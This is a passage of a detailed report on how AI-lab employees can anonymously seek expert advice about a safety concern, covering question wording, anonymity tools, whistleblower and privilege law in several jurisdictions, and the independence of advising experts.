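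- The facts are unusual.
- The press is covering the matter.
- The readers belong to a small legal community and know each other's work.
- The lawyer has only one client, as a company's in-house lawyer does.

Many AI insiders are in all four situations at once. They have one employer, work in a small field that gets a lot of press coverage, and may be asking about something that has never happened before.

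The committee also gives an example of how much a general question can reveal. A lawyer asks for cases on whether police need a warrant to search a garbage bin outside a house. If readers can tell who the client is, they can also infer that the police searched the client's bin and found something, and that the lawyer wants to keep it out of court but isn't sure of the law. A reader who knew Ana worked at Omega might learn almost as much from her threshold question.

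Readers of an email list can often work out a lawyer's client from the lawyer's name. The UNC School of Government's *Confidentiality Obligations for Local Government Lawyers Participating in Listservs* warns that many local government lawyers will find it impractical, if not impossible, to hide whom they represent, because their email addresses show it. It recommends that they ask about general principles rather than unique facts. Third Opinion's users can do the same, and an intermediary also keeps their names from the experts who read their questions.

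Ana is also worse off than a lawyer when she needs to share real facts. The Colorado Bar Association's *Ethical Duties Pertaining to Lawyers Consulting Other Lawyers About a Client’s Matter* (2019) says that a hypothetical is sometimes not enough and that a lawyer may have to share real facts to get useful guidance. It recommends asking the client first, then sharing only what the consultation reasonably requires. The client will probably agree, because the secrets are the client's own and the client wants the case to go well. Ana's secrets belong to Omega, so asking for permission to share them would reveal a concern she wasn't yet sure she had. When a general question isn't enough, she will probably need her own lawyer.

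### What vagueness costs

If vagueness were free, every insider should ask the broadest question possible. Another invented example shows what it can cost. Suppose that Ana thinks there is a 30 percent chance that her concern is serious. She can stay silent or escalate, and each choice has a cost that depends on the truth:

| | Concern is serious | Concern is not serious |
|---|---|---|
| Ana stays silent | 4 | 0 |
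| Ana escalates | 1 | 2 |

Silence about a serious danger is the worst outcome. Escalating a serious concern is still hard on Ana and the company. A false alarm is worse than a justified escalation because it causes that trouble for nothing.

Without advice, Ana should stay silent, because her expected loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 if she stays silent and 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7 if she escalates.

Now suppose Ana asks an expert who is right 80 percent of the time, both when a concern is serious and when it is not. Imagine 100 insiders in her position, 30 of them with serious concerns. The expert correctly tells 24 of these 30 that their concern is serious, and wrongly tells 14 of the other 70 the same thing. So when Ana hears "serious", there is a 24 in 38 chance, or about 63 percent, that it is true, and she should escalate. When she hears "not serious", she should stay silent. If all 100 follow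 the advice, their losses are 24 × 1 for the serious concerns they escalate, 14 × 2 for the false alarms and 6 × 4 for the serious concerns they don't escalate, which totals 76, or 0.76 each. The advice reduces Ana's average loss by 0.44.

Suppose instead that Ana makes her question so vague that the expert is right only 60 percent of the time. The expert now says "serious" for 18 of the 30 serious concerns and 28 of the 70 others. If Ana hears "serious," the chance that her concern is serious is 18 out of 46, or about 39 percent. With these losses, escalating is better than silence only when that chance is above 40 percent. She should therefore stay silent whatever the expert says, and her expected loss is 1.2, the same as if she had never asked. If she followed the advice, her expected loss would be 1.22.

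Advice is only useful if it could change what Ana does. In this example, the expert has to be right about 61 percent of the time before it can, so advice from an expert who is right 60 percent of the time is worth nothing to her, even though that expert does better than a coin toss. Somebody who started closer to the borderline could use weaker advice. If the initial chance that the concern is serious were 35 percent, hearing "serious" from the 60 percent expert would raise it to about 45 percent, which is enough to justify escalating.

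Asking more experts can also help. If two experts who are each right 60 percent of the time both tell Ana that the concern is serious, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that it is serious rises from 30 to about 49 percent. But their mistakes probably won't be independent if they come from the question's wording. Two experts who don't know how often the attack works may well make the same wrong assumption about it. In that case Ana should improve the question before she looks for a third expert.

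The example also gives a rough way to decide whether to include a detail. Suppose one extra fact would raise the expert's accuracy from 60 to 80 percent, which is worth 0.44 to Ana, and being identified would be a loss of 4 on the same scale. She should then include the fact only if it raises her chance of being identified by less than 11 percentage points. Nobody could estimate these numbers precisely in a real case, but it is still useful to ask whether the expert's answer would change without a given detail. Leaving out the name Kestrel would not change the answer, but leaving out the fact that the model writes code might.

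This arithmetic doesn't fully fit threshold questions, because the expert supplies a standard for what is serious and Ana applies it. Since she knows the facts her question leaves out, she may reach the right conclusion 80 percent of the time with a question so general that the expert alone would be right only 60 percent of the time. But this works only if she reads those facts fairly. An insider who is already frightened, or who badly wants to be reassured, could get a good standard from the expert and apply it wrongly.

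### What doctors lose at a distance

Medicine provides real examples of how this works, since doctors constantly ask specialists about patients the specialists haven't seen. These informal requests are called "curbsides". *From Hallway Chats to Best Practice* (Gwiazdon and Stead, 2026) describes them as ubiquitous in modern medicine, but adds that there is no consensus on how to do them well and that doctors typically learn by watching others.

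Doctors can hide whom they are asking about more easily than AI insiders can. Trip Database's *Patient identifiable information* (2025) describes a question service for clinicians that checks each question for details that identify a patient. In its made-up test, a doctor asks about a Mrs Jane Smith, born in 1856, who has a yeast infection that isn't responding to treatment. The system flags the name and the date of birth. A doctor can delete both and lose little except the patient's age, because thousands of women have the same infection. But when Ana deleted the names from her draft, the rest still pointed to Omega, because few if any other labs would have had the same test result.

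Even when doctors can share the medical facts, specialists often get too few of them. *A web-based telemedicine system for low-resource settings 13 years on* (2013) includes a survey of specialists who answer questions from distant hospitals through a charity, the Swinfen Charitable Trust. In the 108 replies, 92 percent of the specialists said the question was clear, but 30 percent said the information was inadequate. They mostly lacked clinical details, images or test results, though a few lacked information about conditions where the patient was. AI experts who answer threshold questions never see the equivalent of test results, and they would presumably complain more often if they had to judge the case itself.

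The person asking may also not know what to include. In *A qualitative investigation of uninsured patient and primary care provider perspectives*, a 2023 study of written consultations with specialists, one primary care doctor who described the difficulty of passing on secondhand information said, "I sometimes don't know the right questions to ask". That doctor had medical training and had examined the patient, so an AI insider with a worry outside their own specialty is likely to find it harder still. This is a good reason for AIWI's staff to help with the wording, and for the insider to ask which facts matter before asking what they mean.

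Advice at a distance can still be good enough for many purposes. *Transforming healthcare delivery*, another 2023 study, looked at Virtual Hallway, a service through which primary care doctors and nurse practitioners talk to specialists by phone. These callers reported that 511 of 608 calls, or 84 percent, had made an in-person referral unnecessary. That is their own judgment, and it doesn't show that the patients did as well as they would have in a specialist's office. They also said that none of the other 97 calls had been intended to avoid a referral, which is suspicious because it would mean that every call with that aim succeeded. But even if the true figure is much lower, a short conversation clearly settled many questions. However, the specialists could get a missing fact within seconds by asking, while an expert who needs something from Ana has to send a question through AIWI and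 wait for her to log in.

### What the software can and can't hide

Somebody could still identify Ana by tracing her message, however carefully she words it. AIWI accepts questions only through Tor and runs its own copy of GlobaLeaks, open-source software that newsrooms and nonprofits use to receive information anonymously. Its servers are in Germany, on hardware that no other customers use, and it encrypts the disks and the database. AIWI says GlobaLeaks undergoes regular audits and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. Staff read messages on computers running Qubes OS, an operating system that divides a computer into isolated compartments so that an infected file in one can't easily reach the others.

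Users have to secure their own device and connection. AIWI tells them never to use a work computer. It advises them to use a private computer they trust, ideally started with a temporary operating system such as Tails, and to connect from a café or another public network they don't usually use.

AIWI also suggests that users run an open-source language model on their own computer to reword the question and remove their writing style. The model should run locally because an insider who pasted a draft into a commercial chatbot would be sending it to an AI company, possibly their own employer. They should also read the new version carefully, since a small model can change the meaning along with the style. Rewording doesn't hide identifying facts. If only five people knew about the cancelled retest, mentioning it still narrows the possible authors to those five. A voice is harder to disguise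 than writing style, and keeping the camera off during a call, as AIWI advises, doesn't disguise it.

AIWI warns that "100% security is never possible" and that many of the weak points are on the user's side, which it cannot secure. If Ana's employer has put monitoring software on her laptop, the software can record her question as she types it, before Tor or any encryption can protect it.

AIWI's 21-day countdown to deletion restarts whenever the conversation continues, so if Ana's exchange takes a month, her messages could stay on the server for about seven weeks. She can shorten this by asking AIWI to delete everything as soon as she has saved what she needs. Deleting the messages from the server doesn't delete any copies that she or an expert has kept.

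At the launch, the founders warned that a court could obtain conversations they hadn't yet deleted, and they offered to go through the possible scenarios with anybody who was worried. AIWI's staff offer to improve a question after they receive it, but by then the original is on the server, and a court could obtain it even if no expert ever saw it. Ana should therefore take out the names, the test result and the accusation on her own computer before she sends the question, and let AIWI help with what is left.

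## What does the law protect when an employee asks for advice?

The last version of Ana's question contained none of Omega's information, so she can send it to Third Opinion without giving away a secret. If the answer isn't enough and she has to tell somebody about Kestrel, Omega could sue her for revealing its information, fire her, or ask a court to make her adviser repeat what she said. Different rules govern each of these actions, so an insider who is safe from a lawsuit may still lose her job.

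In the United States, the position is roughly this:

| What Ana does | Can Omega sue her? | Can a court make the adviser talk? | Can Omega fire her for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a question with nothing confidential in it | It would have a very weak case | Yes | Usually |
| Tells a lawyer confidential facts | Not under trade-secret law, if she suspects a violation of law | Usually not | Possibly |
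| Tells a technical expert confidential facts | Yes | Yes, with an exception for some experts who work for her lawyer | Usually |

### Asking a general question

A threshold question doesn't break an ordinary NDA because it contains no confidential information, and it doesn't break a non-disparagement agreement because it criticizes nobody. Ana should check whether Omega has a separate rule that staff need permission to discuss their work with outsiders.

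Trade-secret law is not much of a threat either. Ordinary trade-secret theft, which the U.S. Code covers after its *Economic espionage* section, carries up to ten years in prison. But to convict someone, a prosecutor has to show that they meant the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and that they knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. An insider looking for safety advice would rarely have that intent, even if she let a secret slip. Civil claims are easier to bring, because a company can sue over a disclosure that breaches a duty of secrecy without proving that anyone hoped to profit.

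Omega could probably still fire Ana for asking. Most private employees in the United States work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Laws against retaliation generally forbid punishing employees for making a report, and Ana hasn't made one, so her main protection is that Omega doesn't know she asked.

### Telling a lawyer the facts

The U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions* (2018), usually cited as 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), shields individuals from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney. They must disclose it "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

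Ana could therefore tell a lawyer about the malware result and the cancelled retest if she suspected that Omega had broken a law. She probably wouldn't have to decide to report it first, because "investigating" can plausibly include asking a lawyer whether something was illegal.

Much of what worries AI insiders doesn't involve a suspected violation of law, which the immunity requires. Labenz's worry about GPT-4 didn't, so the immunity might not have covered him if he had described the model to a lawyer. New AI laws narrow this gap. California now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If Omega is one of them and its framework required a retest whenever a safeguard failed, the director who cancelled the retest may have broken the law, and Ana has grounds to suspect a violation.

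The immunity also applies only to trade-secret law, while an NDA falls under contract law. Many NDAs make an exception for the employee's own lawyer, and a judge may be reluctant to enforce one that doesn't, but Ana should read hers before she says anything specific. The contract may mention the immunity because, as PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833* explains, an employer who leaves it out can't collect extra damages or legal fees from the employee in a trade-secret case. The rule treats contractors and consultants as employees, but it doesn't excuse anyone who obtains the material by unauthorized means.

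The immunity lets Ana speak, and attorney-client privilege helps keep what she says out of court. Hudspeth quotes an influential American definition of the privilege from a case against the United Shoe Machinery Corporation. The person claiming it must be a client or have "sought to become a client", and must be speaking mainly to get legal help, without strangers present. So the privilege can cover Ana's first conversation with a lawyer even if the lawyer then turns her down. Because strangers can't be present, AIWI staff who introduce her to a lawyer have good reason to leave the call before she starts talking about Kestrel.

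Privilege covers the conversation between a client and their lawyer, but not the underlying facts. Omega's lawyers couldn't ask Ana what she told her lawyer, but they could ask her what she knew about the retest. LSU Law's *Attorney–Client Privilege* explains that if a client tells a friend the same thing they told their lawyer, a court may force the friend to testify. A court could have done the same to Labenz's friends in AI safety.

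An employee's exchanges with a commercial chatbot may not be privileged. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff explained in a *Memorandum* (2026) why privilege did not protect exchanges between Bradley Heppner, a criminal defendant, and an AI platform. According to JD Supra's *Do You Waive Privilege by Using AI?*, Heppner had used Claude on his own initiative, under a privacy policy that allowed the operator to keep and disclose what he typed. Sharing the material with his lawyers later did not make it privileged. The law firm Ogletree notes that Rakoff left room for a different result if the lawyers had directed the work. This is only one district court's ruling, but the principle that sharing material with a lawyer afterwards doesn't make it privileged is well established. If an insider asks a commercial chatbot about a worry and then sends the transcript to a lawyer, a court may still be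 able to get the original.

### Telling an expert directly

Suppose that instead of consulting a lawyer, Ana describes Kestrel to a machine-learning researcher she trusts. The researcher is neither an official nor an attorney, so the immunity in section 1833(b) doesn't appear to apply.

Her best argument would be that she was telling an official "indirectly", through the researcher. This might work for somebody who had already decided to report and needed help passing the information on. It is much less convincing for somebody who was still undecided, since the information might never reach an official. The immunity therefore very probably doesn't cover confiding in an adviser who isn't a lawyer while an insider is still unsure, which is when she most wants advice. By refusing to accept confidential facts through Third Opinion, AIWI protects its users from legal trouble as well as from being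 recognized.

The researcher has no privilege either. A promise of confidentiality keeps an honest expert from telling others what the employee said, but it isn't a defence against a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents.

### Reaching the expert through a lawyer

On its *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* page, AIWI tells insiders that a lawyer can bring in technical experts under attorney-client privilege and so protect the experts' communications from future subpoenas. Whether this is true depends heavily on what the experts do.

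The rule comes from *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a tax case. Louis Kovel, a former Internal Revenue agent with accounting skills, worked for a law firm. A grand jury investigating one of the firm's clients asked Kovel what the client had told him, and he refused to answer. The trial judge held that only lawyers could have attorney-client privilege and sentenced him to a year in prison. On appeal, Judge Henry Friendly set the sentence aside. He thought both sides had taken extreme positions. Kovel claimed that everything clients told him was privileged because he worked for a law firm, and the government claimed that nothing told to an accountant could be. Friendly sent the case back so the lower court could determine the purpose of the conversations.

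Friendly compared the accountant to an interpreter for a lawyer who doesn't speak the client's language, since many lawyers find accounting equally foreign. But Golding Lawyers' *Kovel Letter Attorney Client Privilege Risk in IRS Voluntary Disclosure* quotes the limit he set: "if the advice sought is the accountant's rather than the lawyer's, no privilege exists".

Courts have since extended the principle to other specialists. Karen Owens, a bankruptcy judge in Delaware, collected examples in *David Dunn, as Litigation Trustee for Zohar Litigation Trust-A v. Patriarch Partners* (2025). One court protected the work of an engineer who analysed technical proposals so that lawyers could advise their client, and another was willing to protect a psychiatrist who helped to prepare an insanity defence. But the privilege didn't cover an investment banker whom a lawyer had interviewed to learn about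 a deal. Nor did it cover a third party in data breach litigation that had an agreement modelled on *Kovel*, because it had been investigating what happened. Owens concludes that the specialist has to help the lawyer and client understand each other, or help the lawyer give advice that would otherwise be impossible, and that giving the lawyer helpful or even critical information isn't enough.

An AI researcher could do that, since machine learning is at least as foreign to most lawyers as accounting. Suppose Ana's lawyer needs to know whether Omega broke its safety framework, which requires a retest after any "material" failure. The lawyer asks a researcher whether a success rate of one in five would be material in a coding model, then uses the answer to advise Ana. This conversation has a good chance of being privileged. Now suppose Ana joins the call and asks the researcher whether releasing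 Kestrel would be dangerous. She wants the researcher's own opinion, and the lawyer's presence on the call doesn't make that opinion legal advice.

Unfortunately, unsure insiders usually want to ask the second question. AIWI would be more accurate if it said that a lawyer *may* be able to bring in an expert under privilege when the lawyer needs the expert's help to give legal advice.

Even a good privilege claim can take a lot of work to defend. In Owens's case, three law firms had hired the accounting firm Anchin to help with a tax audit. At least one of the engagement letters said that Anchin would report directly to the lawyers and work solely to help them give legal advice. Owens still found the initial evidence insufficient, partly because Anchin had also been the client's regular tax adviser. She had the parties go through the documents again, then read about 5 percent of the remaining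 1,462 herself before deciding that the privilege applied. Ana's lawyer should therefore hire the expert in writing before their first conversation and keep a record of why the expert's help was necessary.

The parties in that case also relied on the *work product doctrine*, which protects material prepared because of expected litigation. The doctrine is less useful to Ana, who may not expect a lawsuit while she is still wondering whether there is a problem.

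Another difficulty, which AIWI doesn't mention, is that privilege determines whether a court can hear about the conversation with the expert but doesn't give anyone permission to share Omega's trade secrets. Section 1833(b) covers disclosure to an attorney but doesn't list the attorney's experts. A judge might well treat an expert working under a lawyer's direction as part of the lawyer's team. Until one does, the lawyer has good reason to give the expert only what the legal question requires.

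### When an answer becomes evidence

Under AIWI's procedure, employees consult experts before lawyers. That order is sensible for someone who doesn't want to call a lawyer over nothing, but it means the experts' first answers aren't privileged. Even if the same researcher later works for Ana's lawyer, Omega could still try to obtain the earlier correspondence.

Those answers could help her because many whistleblower laws protect a report only if the person making it had a reasonable belief in what they reported. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide that AIWI published with the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a research and policy organization, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe this as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances. If three independent specialists had told Ana that a lab should always retest after such a failure, Omega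 would struggle to show that her belief was unreasonable.

But if the experts had told her that skipping a retest was normal, and she had reported Omega anyway, Omega's lawyers would want to show the judge that advice. She might have had an excellent reason to disagree, because she knew the success rate and the experts didn't, but she would still have to explain why she had asked for their opinion and ignored it. An insider who is already fairly sure they will report, and only wants confirmation, should probably see a lawyer before asking an expert anything.

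### What the European Union requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that member states put into their own laws. Unlike the American rules, it provides for help before people report. Article 13 requires authorities to publish information about confidential advice for "persons contemplating reporting". Article 20 requires states to ensure access to free, independent and comprehensive advice on procedures, remedies and protection against retaliation. Authorities must also have staff who explain the reporting procedures to anyone interested.

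This advice covers how to report and what happens afterwards. A state could fully meet the requirement without providing anyone who could tell Ana whether a one-in-five success rate is alarming.

Protection against retaliation starts later than access to advice. The Directive defines a *reporting person* as someone who reports or publicly discloses information on breaches, and *retaliation* as harmful treatment prompted by a report or public disclosure. If Omega had a Berlin office and dismissed Ana for asking an outside researcher a question, the dismissal wouldn't fit that definition. If she had sent a report the day before and met the Directive's conditions, a court would presume the dismissal was retaliation unless Omega proved otherwise. This gives a nervous employee some incentive to report first and seek advice afterwards, the opposite of what the articles on advice are meant to encourage.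 The Directive does allow national laws that protect workers who consult a trade union or other representative.

It also protects *facilitators*, narrowly defined as natural persons who confidentially help a reporting person with the reporting process "in a work-related context". A colleague who helps Ana write her report would qualify. AIWI wouldn't, because it isn't a natural person. An outside expert who answers an anonymous question wouldn't either, because the expert isn't a colleague and isn't helping with a report, which may never be written.

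The European Union's rules give someone who reports a concern far more protection than American trade-secret immunity does. They aren't liable for revealing trade secrets or breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach, and no employment contract can waive this. The protection extends to volunteers and people working for contractors, and to reports of conduct that is technically legal but defeats the purpose of the rules. But it applies to the report itself, so if Ana told a researcher about Kestrel in March and reported Omega in April, Omega could argue that the March conversation was a separate disclosure that she hadn't needed to make.

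Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the Directive to infringements of the Act, so an insider no longer has to fit an AI concern into an older category such as product safety or data protection. The change doesn't extend protection to people who have only asked for advice.

### Britain and Ireland protect legal advice itself

British and Irish law deal more directly with advice sought before a report. Section 43D of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a "qualifying disclosure" that a worker makes while getting legal advice. The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, and that disclosing it is in the public interest. Danger to somebody's health or safety counts, so the conduct doesn't have to be illegal. An employer who punishes the worker for telling the lawyer acts unlawfully, and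 an NDA is void to the extent that it would prevent the conversation.

Section 9 of Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014 has a similar rule, but it lets workers take confidential facts to a trade union official as well as a barrister or solicitor. The official may know the workplace and have heard the same complaint from others, although an insider whose company has no union presence would first have to find an official to ask.

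In both Britain and the United States, a conversation with a legal adviser is a protected disclosure even if the worker takes no further action, though the American immunity only prevents a trade-secret claim. Neither provision mentions technical experts. A British AI researcher therefore has statutory protection when telling a lawyer about a model's dangerous behavior, but the provision does not cover telling a better-informed friend at a university. Other laws may or may not protect that conversation.

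### What a German court could demand from AIWI

AIWI is based in Berlin and keeps its servers in Germany, so German law matters even to its American users. Section 53 of the German Code of Criminal Procedure lets members of certain professions, including lawyers, doctors, clergy and journalists, refuse to testify about what people told them in confidence. Whistleblower advisers and AI researchers aren't on the list. A prosecutor investigating a crime, which could include the leak of a trade secret, could call AIWI's staff as witnesses and try to seize their records. AIWI publishes research and might claim a journalist's protection, but private advice to one person doesn't look much like journalism.

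Civil courts have a more flexible rule. Under section 383 of the Code of Civil Procedure, people can refuse to testify about facts entrusted to them because of their office, profession or trade, if the nature of those facts calls for secrecy. AIWI could reasonably argue that it qualifies, but an insider shouldn't rely on that. Germany's whistleblower law requires official reporting offices to keep identities confidential, but AIWI isn't one.

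Germany also has a counterpart to *Kovel*. Section 53a of the Code of Criminal Procedure extends a lawyer's right to refuse testimony to people who take part in the lawyer's work under a contract, and the lawyer decides whether they use it. An AI expert hired by a German lawyer would be much better protected from having to testify than the same expert answering a question through Third Opinion.

None of this helps if the expert lives in California, where an American court can order the expert to hand over their copy of the question. A Third Opinion user's strongest protection is still that AIWI doesn't know who they are and deletes what they wrote.

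### California's SB 53 and the federal bill

California's SB 53, which regulates developers of the most advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they disclose certain dangers or violations. Developers may not retaliate against them or use contracts to prevent the disclosure. The protection applies to disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a similar role who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't cover disclosures to a private lawyer or an outside expert.

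Ana works on misuse, so SB 53 may well cover her. If she wrote to her manager, "I think skipping the retest could put people in danger, am I wrong?", she would be asking for advice and possibly also making a protected disclosure. SB 53 would not protect the same message if she sent it to a researcher outside Omega.

Even inside the company, the threshold for protection is high. Ana needs reasonable cause to believe either that Omega has violated the law or that it poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Koch and Abra Ganz of CARMA summarize a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in damage, and only in certain ways. Whether Kestrel's malware could do that is a hard technical question, and Ana might need an outside expert to answer it. AIWI's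 *Publications* page summarizes an article in which Koch and Ganz argue that the law puts too much of the burden on individual whistleblowers instead of on employers.

Congress is considering a broader law, but it has not passed and so protects nobody yet. According to the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) record, Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties, and the Senate referred it to a committee. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* tracker still listed it in committee in July 2026. BillSponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page listed no votes on the House version in January.

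If the AI Whistleblower Protection Act passed, it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law or substantial and specific dangers. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or certain people inside the company, according to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, another analysis by AIWI and CARMA. The bill would also protect people who assist official investigations. As Gitau and colleagues describe it, these protections would not cover someone who has only asked for advice. The bill would stop an employer from enforcing an NDA against someone who had made a protected disclosure, but an insider who was still deciding would remain bound by the NDA.

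The analysis proposes adding a ban on employers impeding or discouraging protected activity, and protection for any covered person who lawfully helps another make a disclosure. The second change would help a colleague who assisted Ana. It would do little for most of Third Opinion's experts, because an independent researcher with no contract with any AI company wouldn't be a covered person, even under the wider definition the analysis proposes.

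Another bill could also change the law in California. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a section on protecting AI whistleblowers and another on the "federalization" of state laws that regulate the development of AI models. If Congress displaced SB 53, the employees it now protects would depend on whatever protection the federal section offered.

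### What AIWI and CARMA recommend

The July 2026 guide by Ganz and Koch includes recommendations on topics ranging from equity to visas, but none on protecting people when they seek advice. This is surprising because Koch's organization runs a service for these people, which the guide describes at the end.

The guide comes closest to covering requests for advice when it recommends protecting people whom an employer perceives "to be, or to become, whistleblowers". If Omega discovered that Ana had written to Third Opinion and fired her because it expected her to go to the attorney general, she would have a claim under such a rule. She might not have one if Omega fired her for discussing her work with outsiders, which is the reason it would naturally give. The guide also recommends presuming retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected activity, but its list of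 protected activities doesn't include asking for advice.

Legislators could close the gap by copying the British rule and protecting workers as soon as they take a reasonable concern to a lawyer. Including the lawyer's technical experts in the rule would also settle whether section 1833(b) covers them.

### The trade-secret objection

A company could object that wider protection would put its trade secrets at risk. The worry is reasonable, because a court can award damages after a rival learns a training method but can't undo the disclosure. Some of the most valuable secrets can be explained in a few sentences. Insiders may also be wrong about whether there is a problem, and then the company has taken the risk for nothing.

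The objection is weak for lawyers and officials. Federal law already lets an insider tell them trade secrets in confidence when the insider suspects a violation, and lawyers have a professional duty to keep those secrets. The European Union forbids authorities to use or disclose trade secrets beyond what they need to follow up a report. A law that also protected the insider's job wouldn't allow any disclosure that isn't already lawful.

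Public disclosure is much riskier for a company, and AIWI's position on it isn't settled. In the guide, Ganz and Koch advise against protecting it in the United States because such protection would be unprecedented there. In the same month, Gitau and colleagues, including Ganz and Koch, proposed adding that protection to the federal bill for cases where other channels have failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious.

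The objection is stronger for independent experts. An AI researcher who hears how Kestrel works may advise a competitor, hope to work for one, or be building something similar. A confidentiality agreement offers some protection, but Omega would have trouble proving that an idea in a rival's next model came from that conversation. A rule that let insiders tell any expert they liked would therefore be hard to defend. Limiting the rule to experts whom a lawyer had hired in writing, after checking for conflicts of interest, would answer most of the objection, if the lawyer could find a researcher who understood the problem and had no stake in the answer.

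## Who are the experts, and how independent are they?

Ana can now send a safe question, but she probably won't know who answers it. AIWI doesn't publish a list of Third Opinion's experts, to protect their privacy. It also says that it probably won't have the right specialist ready when a question arrives, so it looks for new experts each time.

### What AIWI means by independent

AIWI defines an independent expert as someone who doesn't work for, and isn't "in any meaningful way involved" at, an organization related to the insider's own. Its examples are independent researchers, academics, staff of research institutes and think tanks, and lawyers. *Launching Third Opinion*, the founders' December 2024 announcement, adds people with a background in ethics or governance. It calls the consultation "carefully vetted" but doesn't explain what the vetting involves.

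Which experts qualify depends largely on how AIWI interprets "meaningful". Someone on Omega's payroll is clearly excluded. It is less clear whether AIWI would exclude a researcher who left Omega two years ago and still owns shares, or one whose university group depends on an Omega grant. The same question applies to researchers who need Omega's permission to test its models or have applied for a job there.

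AIWI would also have trouble applying a stricter definition, because it asks insiders only what type of organization they work for. If Ana answers "an AI lab", the staff can't tell whether a former Omega researcher has a conflict of interest. To be safe, they would have to exclude everyone with ties to any lab, including many of the people who understand her question best. Ana can't check for conflicts alone either, because by default she doesn't know who the experts are.

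Ana can avoid this problem by insisting on knowing each expert's name, or by proposing people whose careers she has looked up. But most of us would propose researchers we already agree with, and if Ana proposes her old thesis adviser, the adviser may guess who is asking.

### Ties to the labs

Labenz saw how a company can put pressure on outside experts. While testing GPT-4, he began working with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and had its own access to the model. On The Cognitive Revolution, he recalled asking OpenAI, when it removed him from the red team, whether it would also stop him from contributing to METR's work. By his account, OpenAI replied that it couldn't really control that, but that when it came to renew its engagement with METR, it would consider "who they're working with and whether those people can be trusted". Labenz called this a pretty overt threat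 to METR's access. Koch agreed, and said later in the conversation that evaluation companies have a conflict of interest because OpenAI can refuse them future access.

Access also makes their opinions better. Labenz gave OpenAI substantial credit for how it treated outside testers of GPT-5 in 2025. METR reached firmer conclusions than testing alone would have allowed, because OpenAI also told it about how the model was made. METR could also read the model's written reasoning. Researchers who have never had such access are more independent of OpenAI, but they may not know which safeguards are practical or how often tests go wrong. Someone who has worked on a lab's misuse team might quickly tell Ana things that an outsider would have to guess.

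Third Opinion's anonymity makes some of these ties less harmful than elsewhere. An expert who owns Omega shares can't tell that Ana's question is about Omega, and no lab will see the answer, so nobody can reward the expert for being lenient. Experts can still have biases that apply to any lab. A former safety manager who used to skip retests has a reason to call skipping them normal, whichever lab the question is about. A researcher who left a lab after a bitter argument may be too harsh on all of them.

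A tip-off would do more harm. An expert who hopes for a job at Omega could mention to a friend there that someone seems unhappy about retesting. If three experts had seen the question, Ana and AIWI would struggle to prove which of them had talked. But an expert who depends on a lab for access has a strong reason to keep quiet about advising insiders, and perhaps a stronger reason not to advise them at all. The kind of pressure Labenz describes may therefore drive away some of Third Opinion's best experts, even if it doesn't bias any answers.

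### A lean towards alarm

Experts without ties to AI companies can have a different bias, because people who volunteer to help worried insiders are probably more worried than the average machine-learning researcher. AIWI says its experts take part because they care about responsible AI development and want their research to reach the people who need it. The founders announced the service on LessWrong, a forum popular with people concerned about AI risk, and said their advisers came from AI safety, law and journalism. Labenz's friends in AI safety had shared a worry that he later partly dropped.

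Money may strengthen this lean. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Jaan Tallinn funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives most of its grants to work on existential risk from AI, and his priorities include efforts to restrict AI. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project*, an entry the wiki marks as needing attention, lists a grant of about $2 million from the fund's 2025 round, including matching money. The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts of very rapid AI progress. A researcher there depends for a salary on donors who take the danger seriously, not on an AI company. The researcher may still be right, and the donors may have chosen people who were already worried. But if Ana consults three experts who share the same funder and friends, their opinions are not three independent checks on her judgment.

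An expert's lean is easier to allow for when Ana knows about it. Take again 100 insiders in Ana's position, 30 of whom have serious concerns, and suppose an alarm-prone expert calls 27 of those 30 serious, but also 35 of the other 70. When this expert says "serious", the chance that the concern is serious is 27 in 62, about 44 percent, which is just above the 40 percent at which Ana should escalate. When the expert says "not serious", the chance is only 3 in 38, about 8 percent. Reassurance from an alarm-prone expert is therefore much stronger evidence than a warning from one.

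The reverse is true for an expert who is too comfortable with the labs. So if Ana can choose two experts, she should try to get one from each side. She may not need their names for this, because AIWI could tell her that one used to work at a lab and the other never has.

### What the experts promise

AIWI says its terms forbid experts to tell any third party about the question, the answers or that the question came through Third Opinion. But experts may let the question inform their research. AIWI argues that it couldn't impose a stricter rule, since good experts will very likely have already been working on the same or a related question.

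Other organizations ask for more. The World Health Organization requires evaluators of manufacturers' product dossiers to keep what they read confidential and not to use it. It exempts anything evaluators can clearly show they already knew, which addresses AIWI's difficulty but means keeping records. But the dossiers can contain real secrets, whereas a question to Third Opinion shouldn't, so AIWI's looser rule is reasonable if the insider has worded the question well.

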